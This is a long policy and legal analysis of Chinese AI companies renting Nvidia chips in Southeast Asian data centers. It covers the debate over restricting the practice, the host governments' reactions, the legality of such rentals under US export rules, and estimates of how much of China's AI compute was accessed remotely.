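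It's also unclear who would rent Chinese chips in Malaysia. Companies such as INF Tech went abroad because they couldn't buy Blackwell chips in China, and they can use Huawei's chips at home. If Washington had stopped them from renting Nvidia chips, much of their demand would probably have left Southeast Asia rather than gone to a Chinese supplier there. Nvidia would have lost those sales, but far from all of its business in Asia.

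Nvidia's warning is more persuasive in the long term. Huawei used the Shanghai conference to present a system of 8,192 linked chips, and Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip equal to the H200 in 2028. A data center operator planning for the 2030s could reasonably want a supplier whose sales don't depend on changes in US policy.

Beijing also partly decides whether renting keeps Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that most Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, which supports Nvidia's argument. But it also describes Beijing as moving simpler work to domestic chips while using imported ones to keep its best models competitive. The committee quotes Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's chip industry association, as saying that China imports chips to help it catch up. He was talking about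 chips that China buys, but a company planning to switch to Chinese hardware as soon as it could would have the same reason to rent.

In its statement, Nvidia also cites its vetting of cloud partners. But that vetting covers the companies that operate the chips, while most critics worry about the customers who rent them. Megaspeed also bought heavily before Nvidia cut it off.

### Leverage in both directions

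Some defenders of renting would keep it partly so that Washington could threaten to end it. The United States could quickly cut off Chinese AI companies' access to the rented chips they depend on if their work became more dangerous. But the administration "can pull this lever only once," as Tan puts it in setting out the argument. If it acted too early, it would gain little and lose the threat before it was needed.

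Cutting off the rented chips is said to work as leverage only once. Governments fairly often suspend export rules and bring them back, but they can't easily restore Chinese companies' dependence on the chips. A company that lost its chips two years into a seven-year contract would be slow to sign another, and would put more effort into running its software on Chinese hardware.

The threat of cutting off access also weakens over time. If China can make its own H200-class chips in 2028, losing access to American chips will hurt it less than it would have in 2026. Anyone who wants to save the threat for later should be able to say roughly when they would use it and what Chinese companies would have to do to trigger it.

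Supporters of restrictions think ending the rentals would increase American leverage. The Trump administration has used export licenses in negotiations, and a license for an H200 is worth less to Beijing while Chinese companies can rent faster Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Without the rentals, China would have more reason to bargain for chips only slightly better than its own. Tan describes Beijing's response to the H200 offer as lukewarm, which fits this view.

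The evidence on whether Beijing wants Nvidia's chips is mixed, however. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Beijing approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance after BIS relaxed its policy, and cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. If so, the companies wanted to buy chips even while they were renting better ones.

The two arguments can be combined. Tan notes that a law like Lawler's would give Washington something to bargain with even if BIS never issued a rule under it. Chinese companies could keep renting, but Beijing would know that the United States had clear authority to stop them. Before November 2026, real doubt about whether BIS had that authority made a threat to stop the renting less credible.

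### What Washington could see

Renting may also help American intelligence agencies. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to do it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. Agencies might therefore learn about a Chinese developer's capabilities from its use of an American cloud. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question that Congress should examine before it stops the renting.

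The argument is much stronger for rentals from American providers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because the law that Tan cites applies to them and not to Indosat, Datasection or Aolani. American agencies may have other ways of learning what happens in the latter three companies' data centers. If the US government wanted to watch Chinese developers at work, it would have done better to steer them toward American clouds than to leave them renting in Southeast Asia.

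The government seems to have seen less than this argument implies, even in American clouds. Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud came to light only through the Reuters review of Chinese tenders, according to the article in Issues in Science and Technology. The intelligence agencies may have known and said nothing, but in August 2026, years after the practice began, the enforcement staff at BIS were still drawing up a list of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely.

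Some tenants also hide their identities. Alibaba used Nvidia chips at Megaspeed in Malaysia through a shell company in Singapore, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web describes. A Cayman Islands company controlled the shell, and Alibaba ultimately owned the Cayman company. The rules allowed the rental, so Alibaba may have used the shell to avoid publicity or in case the rules changed.

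### Rare earths and Chinese chips

Opponents of restrictions expect China to retaliate, as it did in 2025. That year the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to this and to American tariffs with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. The two governments then suspended their measures under a one-year truce.

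Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets and that American arms manufacturers depend on them. He regards the truce as a tactical pause, after which Beijing could impose the limits again. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) links to a Straits Times report that China warned of retaliation over the American chip restrictions of November 2026.

Supporters of controls can draw a different lesson from 2025. The Trump administration kept its access to rare earths partly by suspending the rule on subsidiaries, so the new rule had given it something to trade. The benefit was limited, though, because the United States gave up a new restriction to recover supplies it had before. The episode is also only loosely comparable to a ban on cloud rentals. Such a ban would affect fewer companies than the subsidiary rule, though they would include some of the largest in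 China. Beijing may also have been responding to tariffs, so it is hard to tell how much of its response the subsidiary rule provoked.

Opponents also expect that stopping the renting would speed up the development of Chinese chips. Companies that can't rent Nvidia chips would buy from Huawei, and their money and engineering work would improve Huawei's products. Critics described by Graylin and colleagues add that China's workarounds tend to become permanent, while Washington can change its export controls at any time.

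The House Select Committee on the CCP answers that Beijing chose to pursue self-reliance long ago. China set the goal of controlling its own technology in a 2015 industrial plan and a 2017 national AI strategy, and has confirmed it in two five-year plans since. The committee writes that nobody disputes China's intention to make its own advanced chips, and that the question is whether American policy should help it until it can. This is a good answer to the claim that restrictions would give China a new goal, but a weaker one to the claim that they would make it work faster, since a government can have a goal for ten years and still work harder at it after a shock.

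Graylin saw some of both effects in Shanghai. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones and said that adapting models to them took up engineers' time. Supporters of controls would call that success. He also found that companies had reorganized around the shortage and now treated it as a condition to manage. He concluded that the controls do hamper the companies but that tightening them further would achieve less than before.

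Chinese developers also raised a safety objection with him. Several said that laboratories with too little compute cut corners on testing, so if the United States is worried about dangerous AI, it should want them to have more. But he also reports that these laboratories generally treat safety as complying with government rules rather than as a research priority, so they might well have used extra chips for other work.

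### What the host governments said

Restrictions on renting also impose American rules on data centers in other countries. Tan predicted in May 2026 that host countries would lose money and business relationships as a result, and that friction with Southeast Asia in particular would worsen. Malaysia and Singapore gave their views in November 2026, some before Commerce issued its rule on remote access and most in the days after.

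Malaysia has the most at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). Malaysia also has strong reason to avoid offending the United States, China or Singapore. The United States was its largest foreign investor in those nine months, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each contributed about RM38 billion.

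On November 12, four days before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the country was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. He also said that he had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. If a company buys chips for its own data centers, he said, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use." AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports these remarks. Johari was concerned about companies sending chips out of Malaysia, which he distinguished from using them inside the country. American law made much the same distinction at the time.

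After the rule came out, he told Reuters that operators should comply with it and that it would give investors "clear direction." He wanted Washington to explain how licensing would work and what the rule meant for companies that provide data center services to third parties. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and that "we cannot simply accuse," according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By then Malaysia had begun investigating the Megaspeed unit after all.

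Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that use Singapore to get around them. He offered to help American officials carry out checks there, as Singapore had done at Megaspeed in June 2025. Tham reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most of the chips went straight to other countries, so Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on that trade. He was more concerned about chips for companies and data centers in Singapore.

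Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said she would work to secure "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. The country's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

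None of these officials defended Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips or called the American rule illegitimate. The friction was milder than Tan had expected, at least in public and in the first weeks. But the governments had good reason to be polite, because Commerce had said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and had named import restrictions among the possible penalties.

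The financial costs may take longer to appear. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects with mostly Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen." This is one anonymous person's guess, but it suggests that some people in the industry thought much of that capacity depended on Chinese tenants.

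### Letting Chinese companies rent, but under their own names

A middle position would allow renting but require providers to find out who their customers are and tell the US government. Banks must already check identities and report suspicious activity under similar know-your-customer (KYC) rules. The fellow writing in Issues in Science and Technology wants the same for cloud companies, which have no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they know. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have imposed such a duty on American providers.

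Critics worry that this would amount to government surveillance of private computing. The CNAS fellow replies that officials would learn who the customer is, not what the customer runs. Providers already collect some of this information, particularly from large customers. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that Washington couldn't tell from KYC alone whether a customer was training a weapons system or a shopping assistant.

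Under Tan's proposal, providers would apply strict identity rules to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and a renter's use of more than a certain amount of compute would trigger an audit. BIS would review license applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model. Companies that rent servers for video streaming or storage could continue as before.

A determined customer could get around this by splitting a training run among several data centers to hide its total size, renting through shell companies, or disguising its location with a virtual private network. Alibaba's arrangement shows that shell companies are a practical problem, since Megaspeed would have had to look behind two companies to find the real customer. BIS is also short of staff. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that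 the bureau is already stretched by its work on hardware exports.

A more basic difficulty is that the operators in the biggest known deals knew who their customers were. Indosat knew it was renting to INF Tech, and Aolani knew it was renting to ByteDance. With a reporting rule, US officials would have learned those names sooner, but the rule wouldn't have stopped either deal unless officials were also willing to refuse some customers.

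The middle position suits people who mainly worry about military users renting chips in secret, and it would give the intelligence agencies much of what they want. It does little to address the select committee's objection to ByteDance training models on Blackwell chips under its own name. The CNAS fellow also considers it incomplete, and supports Lawler's bill but sees customer checks as the starting point for enforcing it.

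Commerce's November 2026 rule borrowed from several of these positions. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, it requires licenses for data centers that serve companies headquartered in China, but only above 12 million units of total TPP. That threshold equals about 750 H100s or 300 B200s. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

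### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about how Beijing would respond to a lasting cutoff and when Huawei will catch up, which nobody can yet say. But the arguments also rest on claims about the years before November 2026, and four of those claims can be checked against evidence.

One question is whether the renting was lawful. Nvidia's defense and host governments' treatment of the operators both depend on the answer. If some of the deals broke existing rules, Washington needed better enforcement at least as much as it needed a new law.

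The scale of the renting also matters. Stopping a startup from renting a few thousand chips would hardly justify the risk of another fight over rare earths. But if rented chips made up a large share of Chinese companies' total compute, the export controls were limiting those companies much less than the US government intended.

The military argument, the commercial argument and the value of being able to cut off access all depend on who rented the chips and what they used them for, such as training frontier models or serving customers abroad.

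The last question is whether Washington had the power to stop the renting. BIS's restraint before November 2026 made sense as a way to hold a threat in reserve only if BIS had the authority to carry out that threat.

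## Was the renting lawful?

Tan called the rentals "perfectly legal," which is true of the simplest kind. If a Chinese company rented time on chips that a Malaysian operator already owned, nobody broke a US export rule unless the work was for weapons or military intelligence. But a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy the same chips without a license. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether an operator could lawfully buy a whole cluster for one Chinese tenant, as Indosat did in Jakarta.

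In every rental, a seller ships chips to the operator, and the operator sells computing time to the tenant. Long before the AI chip controls, BIS decided that selling computing time is not an export. But it never exempted the shipment, so most of the legal argument is about whom the chips were for when they shipped.

### Selling computing time

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR covered businesses that store customers' data or run programs for them over the internet. BIS replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies its regulations to the facts a company describes. BIS (2009) concluded that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

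Cloud companies therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. If a foreign customer sent its results across a border, the provider was not the exporter of those results either. A provider could still fall under the rules if it sent the customer any controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical advice on using the system.

DeButts (2014) counts three BIS opinions on cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The third is the most useful for understanding chip rentals. A company had asked about an online store whose customers used software on its servers without downloading it. Some was encryption software that certain foreign governments could not receive without a license. BIS reasoned in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that a foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. Those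 governments could therefore use the software remotely without a license. Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips abroad were in much the same position.

The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license.

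But the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the first two opinions covered only a few situations and made the user of a cloud service, not the provider, responsible for compliance. Relying on the user works tolerably well when it is an American manufacturer storing its blueprints, but much less well when it is a company in Shanghai that US officials can't easily inspect.

BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company that wrote to BIS described pooled machines, where a customer's work runs on whichever machine has room, and said the provider could not see what its customers were running. INF Tech reserved 32 specific racks, but BIS's basic reasoning still applies because nobody shipped anything to INF Tech.

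Some computers left the United States on condition that nationals of certain countries did not use them, even remotely. In the same opinion, BIS wrote that such conditions still applied when the computers provided a cloud service. It excused providers only where the machines were pooled, so that a customer's work might run on many at once and nobody could tell which. An operator renting out 32 identified racks couldn't use that exception.

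This rarely mattered in Malaysia and Indonesia, because an operator that needed no license had no license conditions to obey. When BIS issued a license, it could restrict who used the chips remotely as well as who bought them. Its January 2026 policy on the H200, for example, requires applicants to prevent remote use by parties barred under part 744 of the EAR, which covers restricted users and uses.

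### What still required a license

The headquarters rule restricted Chinese companies most directly. It covers advanced chips and computers that contain them. Sellers have to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ownership up to the people who ultimately benefit from it. A Malaysian distributor needs a license even to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city, because the EAR also cover transfers within a foreign country.

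Having a Chinese shareholder does not automatically make a buyer Chinese for this purpose. For example, GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, but that stake would not ordinarily make it DayOne's ultimate parent.

The Entity List restricts companies by name, wherever they take delivery. In 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but the extension lasted only about six weeks before the truce with China. BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). During that year a listed company's restrictions usually didn't apply to its unlisted subsidiaries, though the headquarters rule still did if the parent was Chinese. Inspur's stake in Aivres's parent company was too small by itself to bring Aivres under the extension.

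The weapons controls, however, can apply to services as well as shipments. BIS noted in its 2009 opinion that Americans need a license for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, including China. The same applies to chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability. An American cloud company could not rent servers without a license to a customer it knew was designing missiles in China, even though renting out servers was otherwise outside the EAR.

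In May 2025 BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China and other Country Group D:5 countries. Supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a license if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train such models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who supported such training could also need a license. BIS based the statement on its existing controls over those uses and did not extend them to models for online shopping or finance.

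BIS also advised exporters on how to spot suspicious data centers. It recommended getting written assurance that a center has the infrastructure to run the servers it is ordering, and looking harder at any center able to supply more than 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. The second precaution was needed because a center that large might give countries of concern enough chips to train AI models, according to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. So BIS had rented compute in mind in May 2025, but it asked exporters to take more care and did not tell them that every Chinese tenant required a license.

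### A year of doubt about the headquarters rule

The same month, BIS accidentally made the headquarters rule harder to understand. The EAR divide advanced chips into an upper category, ".a", which includes Blackwell, and a lower one, ".b". The headquarters rule originally covered both in section 744.23. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters rule for the upper category to section 742.6 and made it part of a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

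Exporters then had to work out whether the older requirement still applied after the move. If BIS was not enforcing any of the worldwide requirement in section 742.6, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy Blackwell chips as freely as a Singaporean bank. If BIS was not enforcing only what was new in January 2025, the subsidiary still needed a license. The first reading was never very plausible, because it would have lifted controls on the fastest chips while keeping them on slower ones, whose rule had not moved. But exporters had little to go on except the press release announcing the policy, because BIS had left the regulations unchanged.

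On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office decided that the policy of non-enforcement was a "rule" that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

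On May 31, BIS confirmed that it still enforced the headquarters rule for the upper category. The agency had received questions about this, and it wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that "the answer is yes." The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements had never affected it.

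On this view, the law had not changed, and anyone who had sold Blackwell chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a license during the past year had probably broken it. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) acknowledges that confusion across the industry may have led to accidental violations. BIS had pointed readers to its procedure for companies that report their own violations, and the firm took this as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

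BIS offered some relief by allowing "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise complied with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The relief plainly helps a local company that made an honest mistake, but it is less clear whether it helps a Chinese subsidiary that bought its chips without a license, because the purchase itself was inconsistent with the EAR.

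BIS did not mention remote access in the guidance. It was answering a question about companies that acquire chips, and its answer did not change the legal position of companies that only rent them.

### Four arrangements

A Chinese company took the least legal risk when it rented from an established Malaysian owner. Nvidia's distributors could supply the owner without a license, the owner was not Chinese, and BIS did not treat the sale of computing time as an export. The rental was clearly lawful if the tenant was not on the Entity List and nobody knew of a forbidden use. The engineers who took their training data to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 seem to have been in this position, assuming the servers' owner had bought them for its general business.

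Those engineers also planned to take their finished models home. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed models, but BIS never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed that control. In any case, under the 2009 opinion, the engineers rather than the data center would have been responsible for taking results abroad.

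If the same company had its Singapore subsidiary buy the chips, the seller needed a license from November 17, 2023 onward, even if the chips never left Singapore or the subsidiary used them only for customers outside China. Without a license, the sale was clearly unlawful, even during the year of confusion, although a seller who had honestly misread the rules might hope for leniency. The same applies to clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for their own use with advanced chips delivered after that date. ChinaTalk's total for remotely accessed compute may therefore include some chips that were sold unlawfully.

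The disputed arrangement is one in which a local company buys chips solely for one Chinese tenant. Indosat came close to this in Jakarta, and Aolani's planned purchase for ByteDance would have been a much larger example.

The argument that these deals were lawful relies on who received the chips. Indosat is an Indonesian company that bought the servers and kept them. BIS describes the headquarters rule as an end-*user* control, which depends on who gets the item, and it needed a separate end-*use* control in November 2026 to cover what a data center does for its tenants. BIS's 2023 request for public comment on cloud providers also supports this argument, since BIS would have had little need to ask if it thought the headquarters rule already covered them.

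The opposing argument is that Indosat was a middleman that wouldn't have ordered the servers without INF Tech, their intended user. Greenberg Traurig advises exporters to consider where the end user is headquartered, not just the "immediate customer," and on a broad reading INF Tech was the end user. BIS's earlier language gives this reading some support. In its October 2024 rule on trusted data centers, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the agency said it had required licenses worldwide for certain uses "conducted on behalf of" companies headquartered in China and similar countries. An operator that buys a cluster to fill one company's order is arguably acting on that company's behalf.

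The argument from receipt is the better account of what BIS had published before November 2026. The export lawyers who told the Wall Street Journal that the Jakarta deal complied with the rules presumably relied on something like it. The argument gets weaker as the tenant takes on more of an owner's rights. If a tenant can buy the chips cheaply when the contract ends, or its own staff run the building, the local company starts to look like an owner in name only. Aolani insisted that its customers had no claim to the chips, which suggests that it saw this risk. If the local owner is secretly a Chinese company's subsidiary, the headquarters rule applies and the sale needed a license.

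The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology to the companies on it. If an operator rented chips it already owned to a listed company and sent that company nothing controlled, the reasoning of the 2009 and 2014 opinions suggests that it needed no license. The 2014 opinion is a particularly close parallel because it allowed users to run software remotely that they couldn't receive without a license. However, it concerned foreign governments and encryption, not companies that the US government had listed for helping the Chinese military.

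The condition in the January 2026 policy that H200 buyers keep out restricted remote users also suggests that BIS saw a gap. This is weak evidence, since agencies often write duties into a license that already exist elsewhere. Buying new chips specifically for a listed tenant would have been much riskier than renting out existing ones, because the supplier would face the same argument about who the real user was, this time involving a listed company. A listed tenant might also be doing military work, which could trigger the weapons controls. And BIS had warned cloud providers in 2009 that Treasury Department sanctions, which are separate from the EAR, might require a license for services to certain people or places. Renting existing chips to a listed company was therefore probably lawful under the EAR, but not clearly so.

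### What BIS wrote about the past in November 2026

In the preamble to the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the control on data centers a "logical extension of existing controls." It explains that a license is already required to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" the companies that the headquarters rule covers.

If "for" in that sentence means that the Chinese company takes delivery, BIS was only restating the headquarters rule, and the sentence does not affect Indosat or Aolani. If it also covers chips bought for a Chinese company's benefit, suppliers may have needed a license for every cluster that an operator bought for a Chinese tenant since November 2023. Aivres would then have broken the law by supplying the Jakarta servers, unless it had a license or did not know about the tenant. Aivres did know, because it had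 found INF Tech as a tenant for Indosat.

BIS had already used the November wording in its May 2026 guidance, where it first wrote of exports "to" Chinese-headquartered entities and later of items "for" them, apparently without intending a difference.

Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's assertions about earlier deployments are open to challenge, and advises data center operators and cloud companies to reassess their enforcement risk and consider raising objections with BIS. They would have plenty of arguments, many of them based on the rule itself.

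BIS calls the restrictions on data centers "new" and puts them in a new section of the EAR. That section requires no license below a threshold of about 300 B200s. INF Tech's 2,304 chips are nearly eight times that number, but an operator that buys 200 B200s for a single Chinese tenant would fall below the threshold. If the headquarters rule already covered chips bought for a tenant's benefit, this operator's supplier would have needed a license since 2023, and the threshold would not help the operator now. Nor would the exemption for recommendation systems help an operator that bought chips for a Chinese online shop.

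The licensing policies also conflict. BIS will decide case by case whether to license data centers with Chinese tenants, but it presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants to receive the chips outside China. If both policies covered a cluster bought for one tenant, BIS would have to review the operator's application case by case and also presume denial.

BIS also added a license requirement for operators that start supplying a large amount of compute to Chinese companies after their chips have arrived, whether or not they took part in the original sale. Before November 2026, BIS had published no such requirement for ordinary commercial customers. In May 2025, when it considered operators training models for Chinese companies, it wrote only about weapons and military intelligence.

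The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fairly reply that an agency may add a detailed rule for a whole class of cases when an older rule already covers some of them. The older rule most likely covers an operator that buys chips to fill one Chinese company's order. On that reading, ordinary rentals would be lawful, but some of the largest deals would be in doubt. It would also explain how BIS could describe the new control as an extension. BIS used similar language in its press release, where it wrote of keeping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, but people can get around a restriction without breaking it, so that phrase supports either view.

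The rule is practical and fairly mild toward existing tenants, since BIS did not order data centers to stop serving them at once. A data center that was already supplying a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026, or by February 17, 2027, to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions." But BIS didn't promise to forgive earlier shipments, and an operator applying for a license may have to disclose whom it has been serving and for whom it bought the chips. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, so operators may have to decide how to describe their old deals before BIS says more about whether those deals were legal.

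## How much of China's AI compute was rented abroad

By spring 2026, Chinese companies were probably getting about a third of their AI compute from chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that they had about 2.8 million H100e available in total, of which they used just over 1 million remotely. It was confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, and its range for the remote portion implies a share between a quarter and a half.

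No official figure exists for how much computing power Chinese companies were getting through remote access. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that BIS did not give one when it announced its rule on remote access in November 2026.

### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk estimated four quantities separately and added them. The shares in the last column follow from its medians.

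| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

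The figure for legal purchases is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies and most of the chips were models that Nvidia made only for China. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls without reporting how many went to Chinese buyers.

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, worth about 499,000 H100e, and 600,000 of the older 910B, worth about 202,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 70,500 H100e. The chip counts are fairly reliable, but the conversion to H100e relies on the makers' advertised speeds.

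The smuggling figure combines estimates for 2024 and 2025. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the median of 140,000 chips from CNAS (2025), which had extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model, and counted each chip as one H100. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation and got a median of 312,000 H100e. That median had been 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by Super Micro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, so one criminal case raised it by 30%.

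Other evidence on smuggling is mixed. Epoch AI added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips and got almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which it considers neither a ceiling nor a floor. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts is about a million H100e, or more if many of the chips were Blackwells. This estimate is from December 2026 and probably includes chips that arrived after ChinaTalk's count.

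ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors are independent, all four estimates are unlikely to be low or high together, so the range is wider than a 90% range should be. Some extra width is harmless here because the author chose many of the inputs from press reports and judgment.

### Simulating the rented part

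ChinaTalk calls its remote access estimate "the mother of all uncertainties." The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the researcher gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, combines the values into a total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's smuggling simulation). The median is the middle result, and the estimate's range covers the central 90% of results.

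The largest inputs to ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access were clusters that Chinese companies built or reserved abroad. The most important was a ByteDance cluster in Johor run with Oracle, the American software and cloud company. ChinaTalk added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia, and a narrow range for INF Tech because its chip count was public. It then used tender documents and other reports to add ranges for ordinary data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia.

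Finally, it applied a multiplier to account for compute that no reporter or researcher has found. The article doesn't give the multiplier's value and leaves the details to data files published alongside it. The multiplier could easily have a large effect. If it were 1.5, for example, and applied to everything else, there would be no direct evidence for a third of the million H100e.

A simulation like this shows how uncertain the total is, given the inputs, but it can't correct wrong inputs. Repeating the draw 200,000 times won't reveal whether the reported clusters are smaller than planned, or whether several reports describe the same chips under different names.

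The estimate also covers clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for their own use, so the rented share is somewhat smaller than the remote share.

### From a quarter to a half

With every part at its median, the remote share is

1,026,000 ÷ 2,842,000 ≈ 36%.

The three other parts come to 1,816,000 H100e. Holding them there and moving only the remote estimate to the ends of its range gives

600,000 ÷ (600,000 + 1,816,000) ≈ 25%

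1,800,000 ÷ (1,800,000 + 1,816,000) ≈ 50%.

The amount of smuggled compute is nearly as uncertain as the amount rented remotely, and it affects the rented share by changing the total. The share falls to 18% with a low remote estimate and a high smuggling estimate, and rises to 54% with the reverse. Those combinations are unlikely, but the range of 25% to 50% treats everything in the total except remote access as known. If a million H100e of smuggled chips had reached China, as the SemiAnalysis figure suggests, and the other medians were right, the share would be about 30%.

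Smuggled chips can also be miscounted as remote access. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, and that Nvidia's audit at first found only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the rest. If the roughly 50,000 chips the audit didn't find at first were Blackwells that had gone to China, and ChinaTalk had counted them as remote, about 125,000 H100e would move from remote access to smuggling. China's total would stay the same, but the remote share would fall from 36% to 32%.

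According to Chinese financing filings reported by Bloomberg and described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, these chips are both rented and smuggled, but they belong with the smuggled chips in this count because they are in China.

### What the known deals add up to

The three best-documented deals make up only a small part of ChinaTalk's remote estimate. At 2.5 H100e for each B200, and counting Tencent's B300s at the same rate, they come to

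- INF Tech in Jakarta: 2,304 × 2.5 = 5,760 H100e
- ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia: 36,000 × 2.5 = 90,000 H100e
- Tencent and Datasection in Japan and Australia: 15,000 × 2.5 = 37,500 H100e

The sum is about 133,000 H100e, or 13% of the median estimate of remote compute. That sum is generous because it includes all of Aolani's planned chips and all of Datasection's. INF Tech's cluster, which was already installed, accounts for about 0.5% of the median.

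To reach ChinaTalk's figure, Chinese companies would need the equivalent of about ten more projects the size of Aolani's. Megaspeed's chips would supply some of that. Its 136,000 chips cost at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, which suggests they were H100s or better. The documented share of the median would rise to 21% if only the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at first are counted, all as H100s, or to 46% if all 136,000 are counted as Blackwells. The true share is probably between the two, provided that nearly all the chips served Chinese customers.

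The Oracle cluster in Johor and Alibaba's other projects presumably account for a good part of the rest. But at least half of the million H100e depends on clusters without a published chip count, small rentals from many cloud companies, and the multiplier.

A million H100e is still plausible given how much capacity was for rent. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that about 9 million H100e were commercially available worldwide. ChinaTalk's median would be 11% of that.

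### Working backward from demand

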